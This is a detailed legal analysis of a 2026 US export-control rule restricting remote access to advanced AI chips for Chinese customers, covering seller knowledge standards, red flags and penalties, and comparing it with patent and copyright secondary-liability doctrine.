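BIS gave data centers that were already supplying Chinese companies above the threshold 90 days from the rule's effective date, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license. An operator that continues without one may "face future export restrictions", which could make it hard to buy more advanced chips. This is a serious threat to a growing data center company, but it matters less to one that has all the chips it needs and expects to use them for several years.

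BIS included a separate 30-day grace period for some shipments already on their way.

### License requirements for five more countries

BIS now also requires licenses to send advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, whoever the data center's customers are. It says chips sent to these countries are more likely than normal to be diverted. In Singapore, for example, US officials suspect the company Megaspeed of passing Nvidia chips to China, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). The Secretary of Commerce can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser.

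The rule also restores license requirements for countries in groups D:1 and D:4. The EAR uses these groups for national-security and missile-technology concerns, and they include Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. The Diffusion Rule had merged the requirements for these countries into its worldwide requirement.

Companies with a US headquarters or ultimate parent can receive chips in the five countries without this license if the exporter reports the transactions. Stan says the reports are monthly. An American cloud company can therefore expand its data center in Johor much more easily than a Malaysian competitor can. The exemption is reasonable on security grounds because the US government can more easily investigate and punish a domestic company, but it also gives American companies a commercial advantage.

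The exemption does not cover § 744.24. If the American company rents more than 12 million TPP in Johor to a Chinese developer, it needs a license, just as its Malaysian competitor would.

Some of these countries assemble and test chips and servers as well as use them. BIS kept License Exception Advanced Compute Manufacturing, which can allow shipments to a company without a Chinese parent for development, production or storage. A Malaysian factory may be able to receive chips under this exception to build into servers, but it could not use them to run its own cloud business.

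BIS also warned governments that tolerate evasion. They could face measures such as US import restrictions, new license requirements, and a lower status in the export control system. BIS could also add the companies involved to the Entity List. These measures could pressure a government that has no controls of its own on remote access, but they could also hurt many companies that had nothing to do with the evasion.

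### The status of earlier rentals

Morrison Foerster reports that BIS made several "contestable" assertions in the November rule about whether earlier data center projects involving Chinese remote users were lawful. Companies that sold chips to these projects or ran them could still face penalties for any violation.

The companies can cite BIS's 2009 and 2014 opinions, which left cloud services outside the EAR. Wiley concludes that, before the November rule, US export controls did not bar a data center from giving remote access to customers in places where sending the chips would have required a license. Crowell & Moring's *House passes Remote Access Security Act to limit adversaries remote access* (January 2026) also says that BIS does not treat cloud services as exports.

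These opinions do not completely settle the matter, because they deal with the cloud service and delivering the chips is a separate event. Suppose a distributor delivered 5,000 H100s to a Malaysian company's data center built for a single Chinese tenant. Under the headquarters test, BIS could argue that the chips were "for" the tenant even though the Malaysian company owned them.

This argument is weaker if BIS applies it to every cloud with Chinese customers. BIS calls § 744.24 a "new control" and a "logical extension of existing controls", and gives it a threshold of 12 million TPP and an exemption for recommendation systems. Those limits would make little sense if every chip used by a Chinese cloud customer had already required a license. Operators with many kinds of customers therefore seem to have the better case. The case of a data center built for one Chinese company is harder to decide,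 and much would depend on what the chip seller knew at delivery.

### The case for the rule and the objections to it

BIS mainly argues that Chinese companies should not be able to rent computing power they are not allowed to own. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule brings controls on remote access closer to those on physical shipments. BIS is worried about the use of advanced models for weapons development, cyber-espionage and disinformation. If the controls on sales are justified, the argument for restricting rentals is hard to fault, because a rented H100 does the same arithmetic as one the customer owns.

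The best argument for allowing rentals is that they leave the hardware outside China. An operator can stop serving a customer within minutes, while a government can rarely recover a chip after delivery. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim et al., 2024) argues that cloud providers can help governments oversee AI development because they know who is using large amounts of computing power and can cut off access. A ban on rentals could push Chinese developers toward smuggled or domestic chips, and the United States would then see less of what they were doing.

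This argument depends on someone checking the customers. Without a reporting requirement or some other oversight, the US government learns little from a rental between a Malaysian company and a Beijing developer. A license could supply that information, and BIS can approve a rental with conditions under its case-by-case review. If BIS refused nearly every application, the rule would work like a ban and lose much of this benefit.

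Companies have until January 19, 2027, to comment, so much of the industry's formal response is still to come. Their complaints about the Diffusion Rule suggest what to expect. In January 2025 Ken Glueck, an Oracle executive, said that the rule would shrink the market for American companies and hand it to Chinese competitors. Nvidia also opposed the rule. The November rule leaves most allied countries without a general license requirement, so this objection is weaker against it than against the Diffusion Rule. The objection is stronger in the five newly restricted countries, where a local company may prefer a Chinese chip that it can buy without waiting for U.S. approval.

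Morrison Foerster advises companies to comment on the threshold and on how BIS adds up computing power. Because the threshold is a fixed number, each new generation of hardware reaches it with fewer chips, and an operator may soon need a license to rent a single rack to a Chinese customer. Operators will probably want BIS to raise the threshold as chips improve, while anyone worried about a particular military capability would want BIS to lower it as software improves.

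Companies had no chance to raise these points before the rule took effect. Johnson reports that the Commerce Department relied on the 2018 export control law to skip the usual notice and comment. BIS said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release. Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". This could become a practical problem, since exporters will ask BIS about terms such as "linked data centers".

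### Remote access bills in Congress

The November rule regulates chips and changes in their use. The *Remote Access Security Act*, a bill in the US Congress, would amend the Export Control Reform Act to let BIS regulate remote access directly. BIS could then require licenses for remote access and penalize violations, as it already can for exports, reexports and transfers.

Representative Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, brought the Remote Access Security Act to the House floor on January 12, 2026, under a procedure that limits debate and requires a two-thirds majority (Congressional Record, 2026). The House passed it by 369 votes to 22. It then went to the Senate Banking Committee (Latham & Watkins, 2026).

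FDD Action's *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026) supported the House and Senate bills in June, arguing that adversaries were using the cloud to access technology they could not physically acquire. The Senate does not appear to have passed either version.

Even with § 744.24 in force, the bill could give BIS clearer authority over Chinese customers that use data centers in the United States, where no chip crosses a border. It would also strengthen the control's legal basis. A Malaysian operator that changes customers could argue that no transfer has occurred, because it remains the end user and still uses its chips to sell cloud services. BIS would reply that serving a Beijing AI developer is a different end use from serving a local bank. That argument is reasonable, but a court might doubt that every important change in a cloud company's customer list changes the end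 use.

Opponents of the rule could also argue that the bill shows BIS lacks this power, because Congress would not need to grant a power the agency already had. But courts usually give little weight to bills that have not become law, and Congress may want to remove any doubt about the agency's power. If the Senate has not acted by January 3, 2027, when the current Congress ends, supporters will have to reintroduce the bill.

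## What a seller must know, ask and avoid encouraging

Most controls on use, such as § 744.24, depend on what the seller knows. A chip designer in California often doesn't know who rents its chips in Malaysia, but that ignorance is only a limited defense under the EAR. BIS can infer knowledge from what a seller chose not to find out, and it can penalize people who help with a violation or deal with the chips afterwards.

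### What counts as knowledge

Under the EAR, a seller has knowledge of a fact if it is sure of the fact or aware of a high probability that the fact is true or will become true. BIS can infer this awareness if the seller consciously disregarded facts it had or willfully avoided learning others. The EAR do not specify how high the probability must be. In 2004 BIS proposed a broader test, under which a seller would know something if a reasonable person would have thought it more likely than not. BIS never adopted the change, so carelessness alone does not amount to knowledge.

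BIS's *Know your customer guidance* explains how companies should act under this standard, though BIS says the guidance does not change or interpret the regulations. A seller may generally rely on what its customer says and repeat it in export documents. It has to check only if it sees a red flag, a sign that something about the deal may be wrong.

BIS also tells companies not to "self-blind" by cutting off information that would normally reach them. For example, a company should not tell its sales staff to stop potential customers from discussing how they plan to use a product. Such a policy does not protect the company, and BIS would usually treat it as a reason for a heavier penalty.

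The rule against self-blinding is less useful after a sale. It bars a chipmaker from cutting off information it would normally receive, but doesn't clearly require the company to collect information it never had. A company that has never tracked its chips after delivery is therefore in a better legal position than one that tracked them and stopped when the results looked bad.

Large companies also have to worry about what their employees know. In July 2025 Cadence, a US maker of chip-design software, agreed to plead guilty and pay more than $140 million over sales to a Chinese military university that used an alias. According to the Justice Department, after the university went on the Entity List, Cadence's head of sales in China told colleagues to use the alias when writing in English and the real name only in Chinese characters. That instruction is strong evidence that someone at Cadence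 knew who the customer was.

### Red flags for AI chips

BIS's older red flags apply to any kind of product. They include a customer who won't discuss the end use, a buyer who declines routine installation or training, and a freight company listed as the final destination. They work reasonably well for accelerators, since few honest buyers would spend $30 million on them and then refuse help installing them.

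BIS has added other red flags for advanced chips. Red Flag 19, from October 2023, covers any product with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory that a customer asks a chip factory to make, whatever the customer says about its performance. In May 2025 BIS published a further list based on diversion schemes it had found. One sign is a buyer that never received advanced chips before October 2022, when the controls began. Another is a data center that can't confirm that it has the power, cooling and space to run its order. For example, a 300-kilowatt building has less than half the power that a thousand H100s need, so a buyer that orders that many for it probably plans to send most of them somewhere else.

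Two red flags from December 2024 are also relevant. The first is a new customer whose managers or lead engineers overlap with those of a company on the Entity List. The second is a request to service or upgrade equipment that a third party altered, after export, for a more advanced use. BIS wrote the second mainly with chipmaking tools in mind, but it would also cover a request to service or upgrade an accelerator that someone had unlocked abroad.

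Red Flag 29, a newer red flag on ownership, is suspended, along with the rest of the rule on companies owned 50 percent or more by listed entities (BIS, *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates*, 2026). According to MassPoint (2025), a law firm's client alert, the red flag would require an exporter that knows a foreign party has a listed owner to find out the size of that owner's stake, or get a license if it can't.

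When a seller sees a red flag, BIS expects it to investigate and ask about the end use, the end user and the destination. If the answers don't resolve the problem, the seller should ask BIS for an advisory opinion or apply for a license. BIS does not prescribe what evidence is enough. A signed promise from the customer seems weak, because a dishonest customer would sign it too. A lease, an electricity contract or a site visit would be much better evidence that a data center is real, though none would show who will rent its chips later.

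### Helping with a violation

A company that exports a chip without a required license violates § 764.2(a) of the EAR. The rest of § 764.2 (full text in BIS's *Part 764*) can apply to a seller whose own shipment was lawful.

Paragraph (b) applies to anyone who helps bring about a violation. Its nine verbs include "cause", "aid", "induce", "permit" and "approve". BIS often uses it against managers. Visual Compliance's *In the Matters of Trilogy International Associates, Inc., William Michael Johnson* (2018) reproduces an order in a case about three unlicensed exports to Russia. BIS charged the company under paragraph (a) and its president under paragraph (b), for causing, aiding or abetting the same exports. Paragraph (b) could also apply to a chipmaker that helped its customer break the law. The paragraph doesn't mention intent, whereas patent and copyright law generally require some form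 of knowledge or intent before a seller is liable for encouraging infringement.

The paragraph applies only if someone does something the EAR prohibit or fails to do something they require. This matters for chips whose capability can change after sale. An operator that unlocks its own chips, in its own building, for the same customers has probably not violated anything. If so, a chipmaker that encouraged the unlocking has not induced a violation.

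Solicitation, in paragraph (c), should not depend on whether the other person does what was asked. If a chipmaker urges a distributor to ship controlled chips to Shenzhen without a license and the distributor refuses, the request is still a violation. Other paragraphs cover conspiracy, false statements to the government, and acts done "with intent to evade" the rules.

### Dealing with chips after a violation

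The offense in paragraph (e) is probably the most important of these for a chipmaker. It prohibits selling, buying, storing, using, transporting, financing or "otherwise servicing" an item with knowledge that a violation has occurred, or is about to occur, in connection with it. A person can commit this offense without having taken part in the original violation. General Prohibition Ten, elsewhere in the EAR, imposes essentially the same ban, and BIS's *Activities involving items that may have been illegally exported or reexported* states that General Prohibition Ten also applies to people outside the United States.

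Suppose a smuggler takes 500 H100s from Malaysia to China without a license. A dealer who buys them, a data center that runs them and a technician who replaces their fans can all violate the EAR if they know the chips' history. The prohibition does not expire, and reselling the chips does not remove it. BIS can permit dealings with such items, for example so that someone can return them.

This prohibition can cover an entire product line. In May 2025, BIS warned companies that Huawei's Ascend AI chips had probably been designed or made with US technology in violation of the EAR, so anyone using them without permission risked a penalty.

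A seller can also commit this offense with its own unlicensed exports. GW Thompson Law describes a case against Unisol, which sent thermal cameras to Ecuador, Mexico and Venezuela without the required licenses after ignoring a warning that the cameras were controlled. BIS charged Unisol with acting with knowledge, though it could have charged the company simply with exporting without a license. Unisol agreed to the allegations.

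Paragraph (e) applies only if a company's knowledge relates to the item in question. A company does not know that a particular server in Kuala Lumpur is stolen or smuggled just because it knows that smugglers exist.

### Penalties, with and without fault

Civil penalties often require no fault. A federal appeals court held in 1993, in *Iran Air v. Kugelman*, that the government could penalize an exporter that did not know it was breaking the rules. BIS (2011) said in its penalty guidance that many violations involve only carelessness, and that it usually settled those cases for a fine or sent a warning letter.

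A company that misreads a data sheet and sends 3A090 chips to China has violated the EAR, even if the mistake was honest. Under § 744.24, a company that sends chips to a Malaysian data center with a hidden Chinese tenant needs a license only if it knows about the tenant. If it doesn't know, it hasn't violated that section. Malaysia's new license requirement applies whatever the seller knows, so it is much easier to enforce.

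The maximum civil penalty for each violation is $374,474 (as set in January 2025) or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. For AI chips, twice the transaction value is nearly always greater. Selling a thousand H100s at $30,000 each would expose the seller to a penalty of up to $60 million. BIS can also deny a company the right to take part in exports, which for most chipmakers would be far worse than a fine.

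Criminal penalties require a willful violation, which generally means the defendant knew the conduct was unlawful. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, and individuals can go to prison for up to 20 years. Prosecutors can use evidence that a person deliberately avoided the facts to help prove what that person knew, but they must still prove willfulness beyond a reasonable doubt.

### License requirements by letter

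BIS can avoid many arguments about what a company knew by telling the company that it needs a license. Several of the EAR's use controls let BIS "inform" a company that a certain product, customer or use carries an unacceptable risk, and lawyers call these notices "is informed" letters. A senior official can give the notice orally, but must put it in writing within two working days.

In August 2022 the government used such a letter to stop Nvidia from selling A100s and H100s to China and Russia without a license, about six weeks before BIS published its first general rule on AI chips. It used the same method for the H20 in April 2025. After that notice, selling H20s to Tencent without a license would have been a violation whether or not Nvidia knew what Tencent was building.

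Letters are fast and hard to misunderstand, but they bind only the companies that receive them. BIS does not normally publish them, so the public learns about them mainly from securities filings and leaks. A competitor that has not received a letter may be able to keep selling a similar chip for a while. However, a company cannot treat the absence of a letter as permission, because the underlying rule still applies if the company has knowledge of a prohibited use.

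### The presumption for chip factories

A chip factory has particular trouble knowing what it is making, because its customer designs the chip and can lie about what it does. In January 2025 BIS explained that contracts can prevent a factory from analyzing the design file, and that a chip's performance can be hard to judge from the file even when analysis is allowed. Chips with fewer than 50 billion transistors could meet the 3A090 thresholds without triggering Red Flag 19. A customer could also order a die just below that number and have another company package it into a product that exceeded the thresholds. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* connects the new rule to TSMC-made chips that had recently reached Huawei, and says the case showed how Chinese firms can use shell companies and intermediary designers.

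These problems led BIS to presume that a factory's advanced logic chips fall under 3A090.a, so the government doesn't have to show that the factory suspected anything. The presumption covers chips made on a 16- or 14-nanometer process or a more advanced one. A factory could originally rebut it with the word of an approved or authorized designer, with its own transistor count if it packaged the chip itself, or with a count from a BIS-approved packaging company.

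The rule is clear to factories, which know which process they used and can count transistors. It also covers many chips that have nothing to do with AI. CSIS points out that a chip well below the performance limits could still be blocked from export if no acceptable party can vouch for it.

The November 2026 rule makes this more likely for some designers. 이 (2026) reports in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* that factories and packagers can no longer use their own transistor counts to overcome the presumption for certain designers. The change covers designers located in the five newly restricted countries or in groups D:1, D:4 or D:5, and those whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of the D groups. For them, the presumption can now be overcome only if the designer is approved or authorized. The rule is meant to stop Chinese investors from setting up a design company in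 Southeast Asia and dividing an AI chip into pieces that each fall below the transistor limit.

In October 2026, a startup in Kuala Lumpur with a networking chip of 5 billion transistors could have had an approved packager confirm the transistor count, and the chip could have shipped without a license. Now the startup needs BIS's approval or the factory needs a license, although the chip may be far below the 3A090 thresholds. The change also hurts packagers. According to 이, the BIS-approved list has 24 of them, six of them Korean, and smaller designers without approved status were the main users of packager confirmation.

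Authorized status is temporary. A Federal Register rule in April 2026 moved its deadline from April 13 to December 31, 2026. According to CSIS's account of the original rule, only designers in Taiwan or close US allies could be authorized, and they would have to apply for full approval once the temporary status ended.

### Five acts by a chipmaker

The presumption applies to factories and packagers, so the rules about knowledge still matter a great deal for a chipmaker that sells finished accelerators. Suppose the designer in the Malaysian example keeps selling its chip, which is locked at a TPP of 2,300 but can reach 5,200.

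Selling the limited chip is clearly lawful if the limit is permanent and the designer knows of no prohibited buyer or use. A company may design a product to fall outside a control, even if that purpose is obvious. After Nvidia did this, Gina Raimondo, then the Commerce Secretary, warned in December 2023 that she would control any chip redesigned around the limit "the very next day". She was threatening to change the rule, which would have been unnecessary if the redesign had already been illegal. If the limit is a lock that the designer can remove, whether the sale is lawful is arguable. Internal emails showing a plan to ship the chips first and sell the keys later would be good evidence of intent and could support a charge of evasion.

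Advertising how to exceed the limit would be a serious mistake, mostly because BIS rates a chip by the highest speed in the manufacturer's literature. If the designer publishes the unlocked speed in a brochure, BIS would treat the chip as having a TPP of 5,200, which puts it under 3A090.a. The designer would then need a license for its next shipment to Malaysia, even if it didn't realize this.

It is less clear whether the brochure induces a violation. It probably doesn't if the designer is only telling a Malaysian operator how to unlock chips for its existing customers, because that operator may be doing nothing illegal. If the designer is telling resellers how to unlock the chips and forward them to Shenzhen without a license, it is soliciting violations, and also inducing them if anyone follows the advice.

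A company in Johor might next ask the designer for engineering help connecting 6,000 unlocked chips. It won't name its tenant, its engineers log in from Shenzhen, and the serial numbers match chips that the designer sold to a data center in Thailand. The designer should stop work and ask questions. If it learns that the chips left Thailand without a required license, helping to connect them would clearly violate General Prohibition Ten.

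The case is harder if the chips' paperwork is in order and only the tenant is in doubt. The cluster has a combined TPP of 31.2 million, far above the limit in § 744.24, so the operator needs a license if it rents the whole cluster to a Chinese company. The designer isn't transferring any chips, but it could be aiding the operator's violation. The logins suggest that the tenant is Chinese but don't prove it, since a Malaysian company can employ engineers in Shenzhen. If the designer went ahead without an answer about the tenant, and the tenant turned out to be Chinese, BIS would have a good argument that the designer had consciously disregarded the facts.

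Routine driver updates are the hardest of the five acts to judge. A company that sends the same update to every customer, with no reason to suspect any of them, is not violating these rules. The driver is usually EAR99 or lightly controlled, and the company doesn't know that a violation has occurred in connection with any particular chip. But if the company knows that an account belongs to a buyer of smuggled chips and keeps sending it updates, it is probably "servicing" those chips. The word ordinarily covers software maintenance, though BIS does not appear to have published guidance on drivers for diverted accelerators.

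A public download page falls between these cases. The company may be certain that some downloads will end up on smuggled chips without knowing which ones. If the prohibition covered this, the company would have to stop publishing drivers, which seems too broad. The answer could change if the update system records serial numbers and locations, because the company might then be able to identify the chips. Turning off those records to avoid learning more would look a lot like self-blinding.

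Finally, the designer might ignore reports of diversion. If a newspaper reports that chips sold through a named distributor have turned up in China, that report is a red flag about the distributor. Filling the distributor's next order without asking questions would be very risky, because BIS can prove knowledge by showing conscious disregard of known facts. What the designer learns later does not turn its earlier sales to the distributor into knowing violations.

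General reports of smuggling are weaker evidence. *Jensen Huang’s Lawyers Are Groaning After Yesterday* (Kuo, 2026) reports that on December 3, 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed people were smuggling computers containing the company's chips. Two days earlier he had told House investigators that he had seen reports of smuggling and did not deny it. *Jensen Huang Admits Selling AI Chips to China Under Oath* (Tangermann, 2026) treats this as an admission that Nvidia itself smuggled chips, which goes well beyond the words it quotes. A case against Nvidia would need evidence of what its employees knew about particular buyers, and when. The testimony does make it harder for the company to dismiss later specific warnings as implausible.

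A chipmaker that discovers a customer's violation has no general duty to report it. *Part 764* says only that a person "may" notify BIS. But the chipmaker must correct its earlier statements to the government if it learns that an important fact has changed, such as the end user named in a license application. If it discovers a significant violation of its own, BIS encourages it to disclose the violation and treats a deliberate decision not to do so as grounds for a heavier penalty.

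## Comparison with patent and copyright liability for encouraging misuse

A chipmaker that encourages its Malaysian customer to unlock 20,000 chips may not be inducing an export violation, because the customer may be doing nothing illegal. Patent and copyright courts have dealt with a similar problem for decades, deciding whether the seller of a lawful product is responsible when some customers use it to infringe. BIS could borrow a rule from these cases. It would work well for some chip sellers but miss others that BIS probably cares about more.

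### Direct, induced and contributory infringement

A patent lets its owner stop other people from making, using, selling or importing an invention in the United States. The patent ends with numbered "claims", which define the invention exactly. A claim can describe a device or a method, and a person infringes a method claim only by carrying out every step.

Section 271 of the Patent Act (35 U.S.C. § 271) sets out the main kinds of infringement:

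- Direct infringement, in § 271(a), means making, using, selling or importing the invention without permission. The infringer doesn't need to know that the patent exists.
- Induced infringement, in § 271(b), means actively encouraging someone else to infringe.
- Contributory infringement, in § 271(c), means selling or importing an important part of the invention while knowing that the part is specially made for infringing use. Ordinary goods with substantial lawful uses, which lawyers call staple articles, don't count.

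Suppose a patent covers a method of cooling server racks. A data center that uses the method without permission infringes directly. A pump company that knows about the patent and sends the data center instructions for the method induces the infringement. A company that knowingly sells a valve useful only for this method contributes to the infringement. A company that sells the data center ordinary pipes isn't liable.

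The Copyright Act has no similar list. Judges worked out when a seller is liable for its customers' copying, and they borrowed heavily from patent law.

### Scanners that infringed only after import

The closest parallel to a chip that crosses a threshold after sale is *Suprema, Inc. v. International Trade Commission* (2015), a dispute over fingerprint scanners that would infringe a patent only after a US customer added software. The Federal Circuit, which hears appeals in nearly all US patent cases, had to decide whether the government could stop the scanners at the border.

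Suprema, a Korean company, made fingerprint scanners that worked only when connected to a computer running custom software. It didn't write that software, but it shipped each scanner with a development kit and a manual for programmers. An American company, Mentalix, imported the scanners, wrote a program called FedSubmit to run them, and sold the two together. A competitor, Cross Match, owned a patent on a method of capturing a fingerprint image, detecting the print's area and shape, and checking their quality. The scanners performed none of those steps at the time they were imported.

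Cross Match complained to the International Trade Commission (ITC), a federal agency that can block imports under Section 337 of the Tariff Act of 1930, which applies to "articles that . . . infringe" a US patent. The ITC found that Mentalix had infringed directly by combining the scanners with its software and using them, and that Suprema had induced that infringement by helping Mentalix adapt the software. It barred the scanners in 2011. A panel of three Federal Circuit judges overturned that part of the decision in 2013 because it thought the infringement had to exist when the goods arrived. The full court disagreed with the panel in August 2015, by six votes to four.

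Judge Reyna, writing for the majority, found the phrase "articles that infringe" ambiguous because the Patent Act treats infringement as something a person does. The court therefore deferred to the ITC's reading. He pointed out that importing an invention did not count as infringement until 1994, so a rule requiring goods to infringe at the moment of import would have let in even ordinary infringing goods before then. He also thought the panel's reading would be an "open invitation" to foreign companies to import products that needed one more modification to infringe. BIS has the same reason to worry about exports of chips that need only a key to unlock restricted capabilities.

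Judge O'Malley, writing for the four dissenters, thought Congress had limited the ITC to goods that infringe when they arrive, with a few exceptions that did not apply. Cross Match did not dispute that the scanners had substantial lawful uses, and a customs officer could not tell by looking at a scanner how its buyer would use it. Cross Match could have sued in an ordinary court, which could award damages and order Mentalix to stop infringing. In a separate dissent, Judge Dyk said that importers in earlier ITC cases had packed the inducing instructions with the goods. Suprema's help to Mentalix was separate from the importation, yet the ITC had barred even scanners that might never infringe, unless the importer certified that they would not.

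The dissenters' worry about customs officers applies less strongly to export controls. An exporter usually applies for a license before it ships, and BIS can ask about the buyer and refuse or set conditions. The officer at the port mainly has to check for a license. The worry about lawful uses also applies to export controls, since most buyers of a locked chip may never unlock it.

*AI and Section 337 Investigations* (Fues and Garg, 2026) applies the case to AI hardware. In its hypothetical example, a company makes car cameras abroad and helps US dealers install lane-keeping software after the cameras arrive. If the combination infringes a patent, the ITC could bar the cameras from import. The paper covers only imports, so applying the same reasoning to chips leaving the United States is an extrapolation.

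The decision may not last. The Federal Circuit deferred to the ITC under a doctrine called *Chevron*, which the Supreme Court abolished in 2024 in *Loper Bright*. The Court said earlier decisions based on *Chevron* were still precedents, but Fues and Garg expect companies to challenge this one. They also see signs that the ITC may narrow the rule by requiring a closer connection between the inducing company and the import.

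The ITC also cannot block software that arrives over the internet. In *ClearCorrect*, another 2015 case, a company sent digital models of patients' teeth from Pakistan to the United States, and the Federal Circuit held that an electronic transmission was not an "article". An unlocking key sent by email would therefore fall outside Section 337, although BIS counts sending the same email abroad as an export.

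### Willful blindness

Suprema said it had not known about Cross Match's patent. That is a defense to inducement, but the Supreme Court had limited it four years earlier in *Global-Tech v. SEB*. In that case, a Hong Kong manufacturer bought an SEB deep fryer abroad, where it carried no US patent markings, and copied everything except its appearance. It then hired a lawyer to check for patents without telling him that it had copied SEB's product. The Court held that inducement requires knowledge that the encouraged acts infringe a patent, and that willful blindness counts as knowledge but recklessness does not. A company is willfully blind if it believes there is a high probability that a fact is true and deliberately avoids confirming it.

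When the scanner case returned to the original Federal Circuit panel, the panel upheld the import ban on this basis (*Suprema, Inc. v. ITC*, 2015). Suprema had researched its competitors and studied another Cross Match patent, which referred to the application that became the infringed patent. It never checked whether that application had become a patent, and it had not asked a lawyer for an opinion. Judge O'Malley wrote for the court that companies don't always have to follow up every reference in a competitor's patent, but Suprema lost because it had researched this competitor closely and designed its scanners for the same market.

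The EAR's definition of knowledge sounds similar but is easier for the government to meet. Suppose a chip seller thinks its customer is very likely a front for a Chinese military laboratory but ships the order anyway. The seller has knowledge under the EAR because it is aware of a high probability. It may not be willfully blind under *Global-Tech*, because it took no deliberate step to avoid the truth. An inducer must also know that the acts it encourages are infringing, while civil export penalties often require no fault.

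### Locked software and missing software

The scanner case was about software that the customer wrote. Two other Federal Circuit decisions deal with functions that the manufacturer had already built at least partly into the product.

In the Federal Circuit's *Finjan, Inc. v. Secure Computing Corporation* (2010), the defendants sold security products containing eight locked software modules, three of which used Finjan's patented way of detecting new viruses. Customers bought a separate key to unlock each module they wanted. The defendants argued that, for the customer, a locked module was the same as one it had never received. A chip designer would make nearly the same argument about locked arithmetic units.

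The judges held that the products infringed Finjan's system claims even before anyone bought a key. Those claims covered a system with a certain capability, and every product contained the code for that capability when it was sold, though a customer needed a key to unlock that code. The judges compared the products to a car, which has an engine even when the engine is off. A jury had awarded $9.18 million, which the trial judge increased by half. Finjan's method claims failed because its only evidence that the defendants had carried out the steps came from a test in Germany.

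The Federal Circuit reached the opposite result in *Nazomi Communications, Inc. v. Nokia Corporation* (2014). Western Digital and Sling Media sold a storage drive and a video device whose processors contained circuits, called Jazelle, for running Java programs faster. The circuits did nothing without enabling software from the processor's designer, Arm, and neither company had licensed or installed it. Nazomi's patent claims required hardware and software that together could perform the claimed function. The court held that the products did not infringe because installing the missing software would have modified them. It distinguished *Finjan* because the key in that case unlocked software already in the product, while Nazomi's theory depended on adding software.

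These outcomes depended heavily on how each patent owner worded its claims. The judges in *Nazomi* discussed an older case in which Intel's claim covered "programmable selection means", and a chip infringed because someone could program it to make the selection. The claim's wording is very close to BIS's 2022 phrase "programmable to have". BIS's encryption policy treats a function as absent if it is securely locked, but patent courts have never had to accept that a good lock is enough to make a function absent.

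The distinction between unlocking and adding would not work well for AI chips. Suppose the Malaysian chip's original firmware contains everything needed to run the disabled arithmetic units except one small file. Under the reasoning in *Nazomi*, the designer could argue that the file added a missing function rather than unlocking an existing one. But the arithmetic units are the expensive part, and they are already in Malaysia. A designer could have its chip treated as lacking the function just by leaving out a few lines of code. The Federal Circuit did not decide how to treat a product designed to receive the missing software later, because nobody had suggested that Western Digital or Sling had designed one.

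### Parts and software sent abroad

US patent law mostly covers only acts within the United States. In *Deepsouth v. Laitram* (1972), a company shipped shrimp-cleaning machines to foreign buyers in parts, which the buyers could assemble in less than an hour. The Supreme Court found no infringement because nobody had made the complete machine in the United States. Congress responded in 1984 with § 271(f), which treats some exports of parts as infringement.

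Section 271(f)(1) covers a company that supplies all or a substantial portion of an invention's parts from the United States and actively induces someone to combine them abroad. The combination must be one that "would infringe the patent if such combination occurred within the United States". In *Life Technologies v. Promega* (2017), the Supreme Court held that a single part is never a substantial portion, however important it is.

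Section 271(f)(2) can apply to a single part, but only if the part is specially made for the invention and has no substantial lawful use. The exporter must know this and intend that someone will combine the part with the invention's other parts abroad. The Federal Circuit has held that the combination doesn't have to happen.

*Microsoft v. AT&T* (2007) applied this law to software. AT&T held a patent on a way of processing recorded speech, and a computer with Windows installed could infringe it. Microsoft sent foreign computer makers a master copy of Windows, on a disk or by electronic transmission, and they made their own copies to install. The Supreme Court held that Microsoft was not liable for the foreign computers, because the copies on them had not come from the United States. It acknowledged that this might be a loophole and left Congress to decide whether to close it.

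If patent law governed the Malaysian chips, the designer could email one firmware file to the operator, let the operator make 20,000 copies, and have a good defense for all of them. Generating 20,000 separate keys in California and sending one for each chip would be riskier. Where the copying happens matters less to BIS, because a license requirement for the first file would cover the whole plan, provided the file's classification called for a license.

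### Selling a device and promoting its misuse

Copyright courts have spent more time on products that some people use lawfully and others don't. In *Sony v. Universal* (1984), film studios sued Sony over its Betamax video recorder because some owners used it to copy films and programs. The Supreme Court ruled 5–4 for Sony. It borrowed the idea of a staple article from patent law and held that Sony could sell a recorder "capable of substantial noninfringing uses" even though Sony knew some buyers would infringe. Many people recorded programs only to watch them later, which the majority considered lawful.

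*MGM v. Grokster* (2005) showed the limit of this protection. Grokster and StreamCast gave away file-sharing software that people used mostly to copy music and films. The copyright owners' expert estimated that nearly 90 percent of the files on one network were copyrighted. The software had lawful uses, but the companies had tried to attract former users of Napster, which had lost a major copyright case. They earned more from advertising as people shared more files, and they made no effort to filter out copyrighted works. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously that a company is liable if it distributes a product with the aim of promoting infringement, as shown by clear statements or other active steps. It added that failing to build a filter would not be enough for liability by itself.

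Some lower courts also held companies liable for knowingly helping an infringer, even without encouragement. The Supreme Court rejected that approach on March 25, 2026, in *Cox v. Sony*. Music companies had sent Cox, an internet provider, more than 160,000 notices about subscribers who were copying songs, and Cox had disconnected very few of those subscribers. Stohr's *Cox Wins US Court Ruling Curbing Music Copyright Suits* reports that a jury awarded the music companies $1 billion in 2019 for more than 10,000 works. An appeals court threw out the damages but agreed that Cox was liable for contributory infringement.

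The Supreme Court reversed that ruling. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026), the Court held that contributory infringement requires intent, which a copyright owner can show only by proving that the provider induced the infringement or offered a service tailored to it. Cox had done neither. Morgan Lewis' *SCOTUS Limits Contributory Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) says this holding upends decades of lower-court decisions that based liability on knowledge.

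All nine justices agreed that Cox should win, but Justices Sotomayor and Jackson did not join the majority's reasoning. Sotomayor wrote for both that the majority "needlessly curtails secondary liability", according to Axios' *SCOTUS sides with Cox in landmark music piracy case* (2026). She would have kept other ways of holding a company responsible, but agreed that the evidence did not show the necessary intent.

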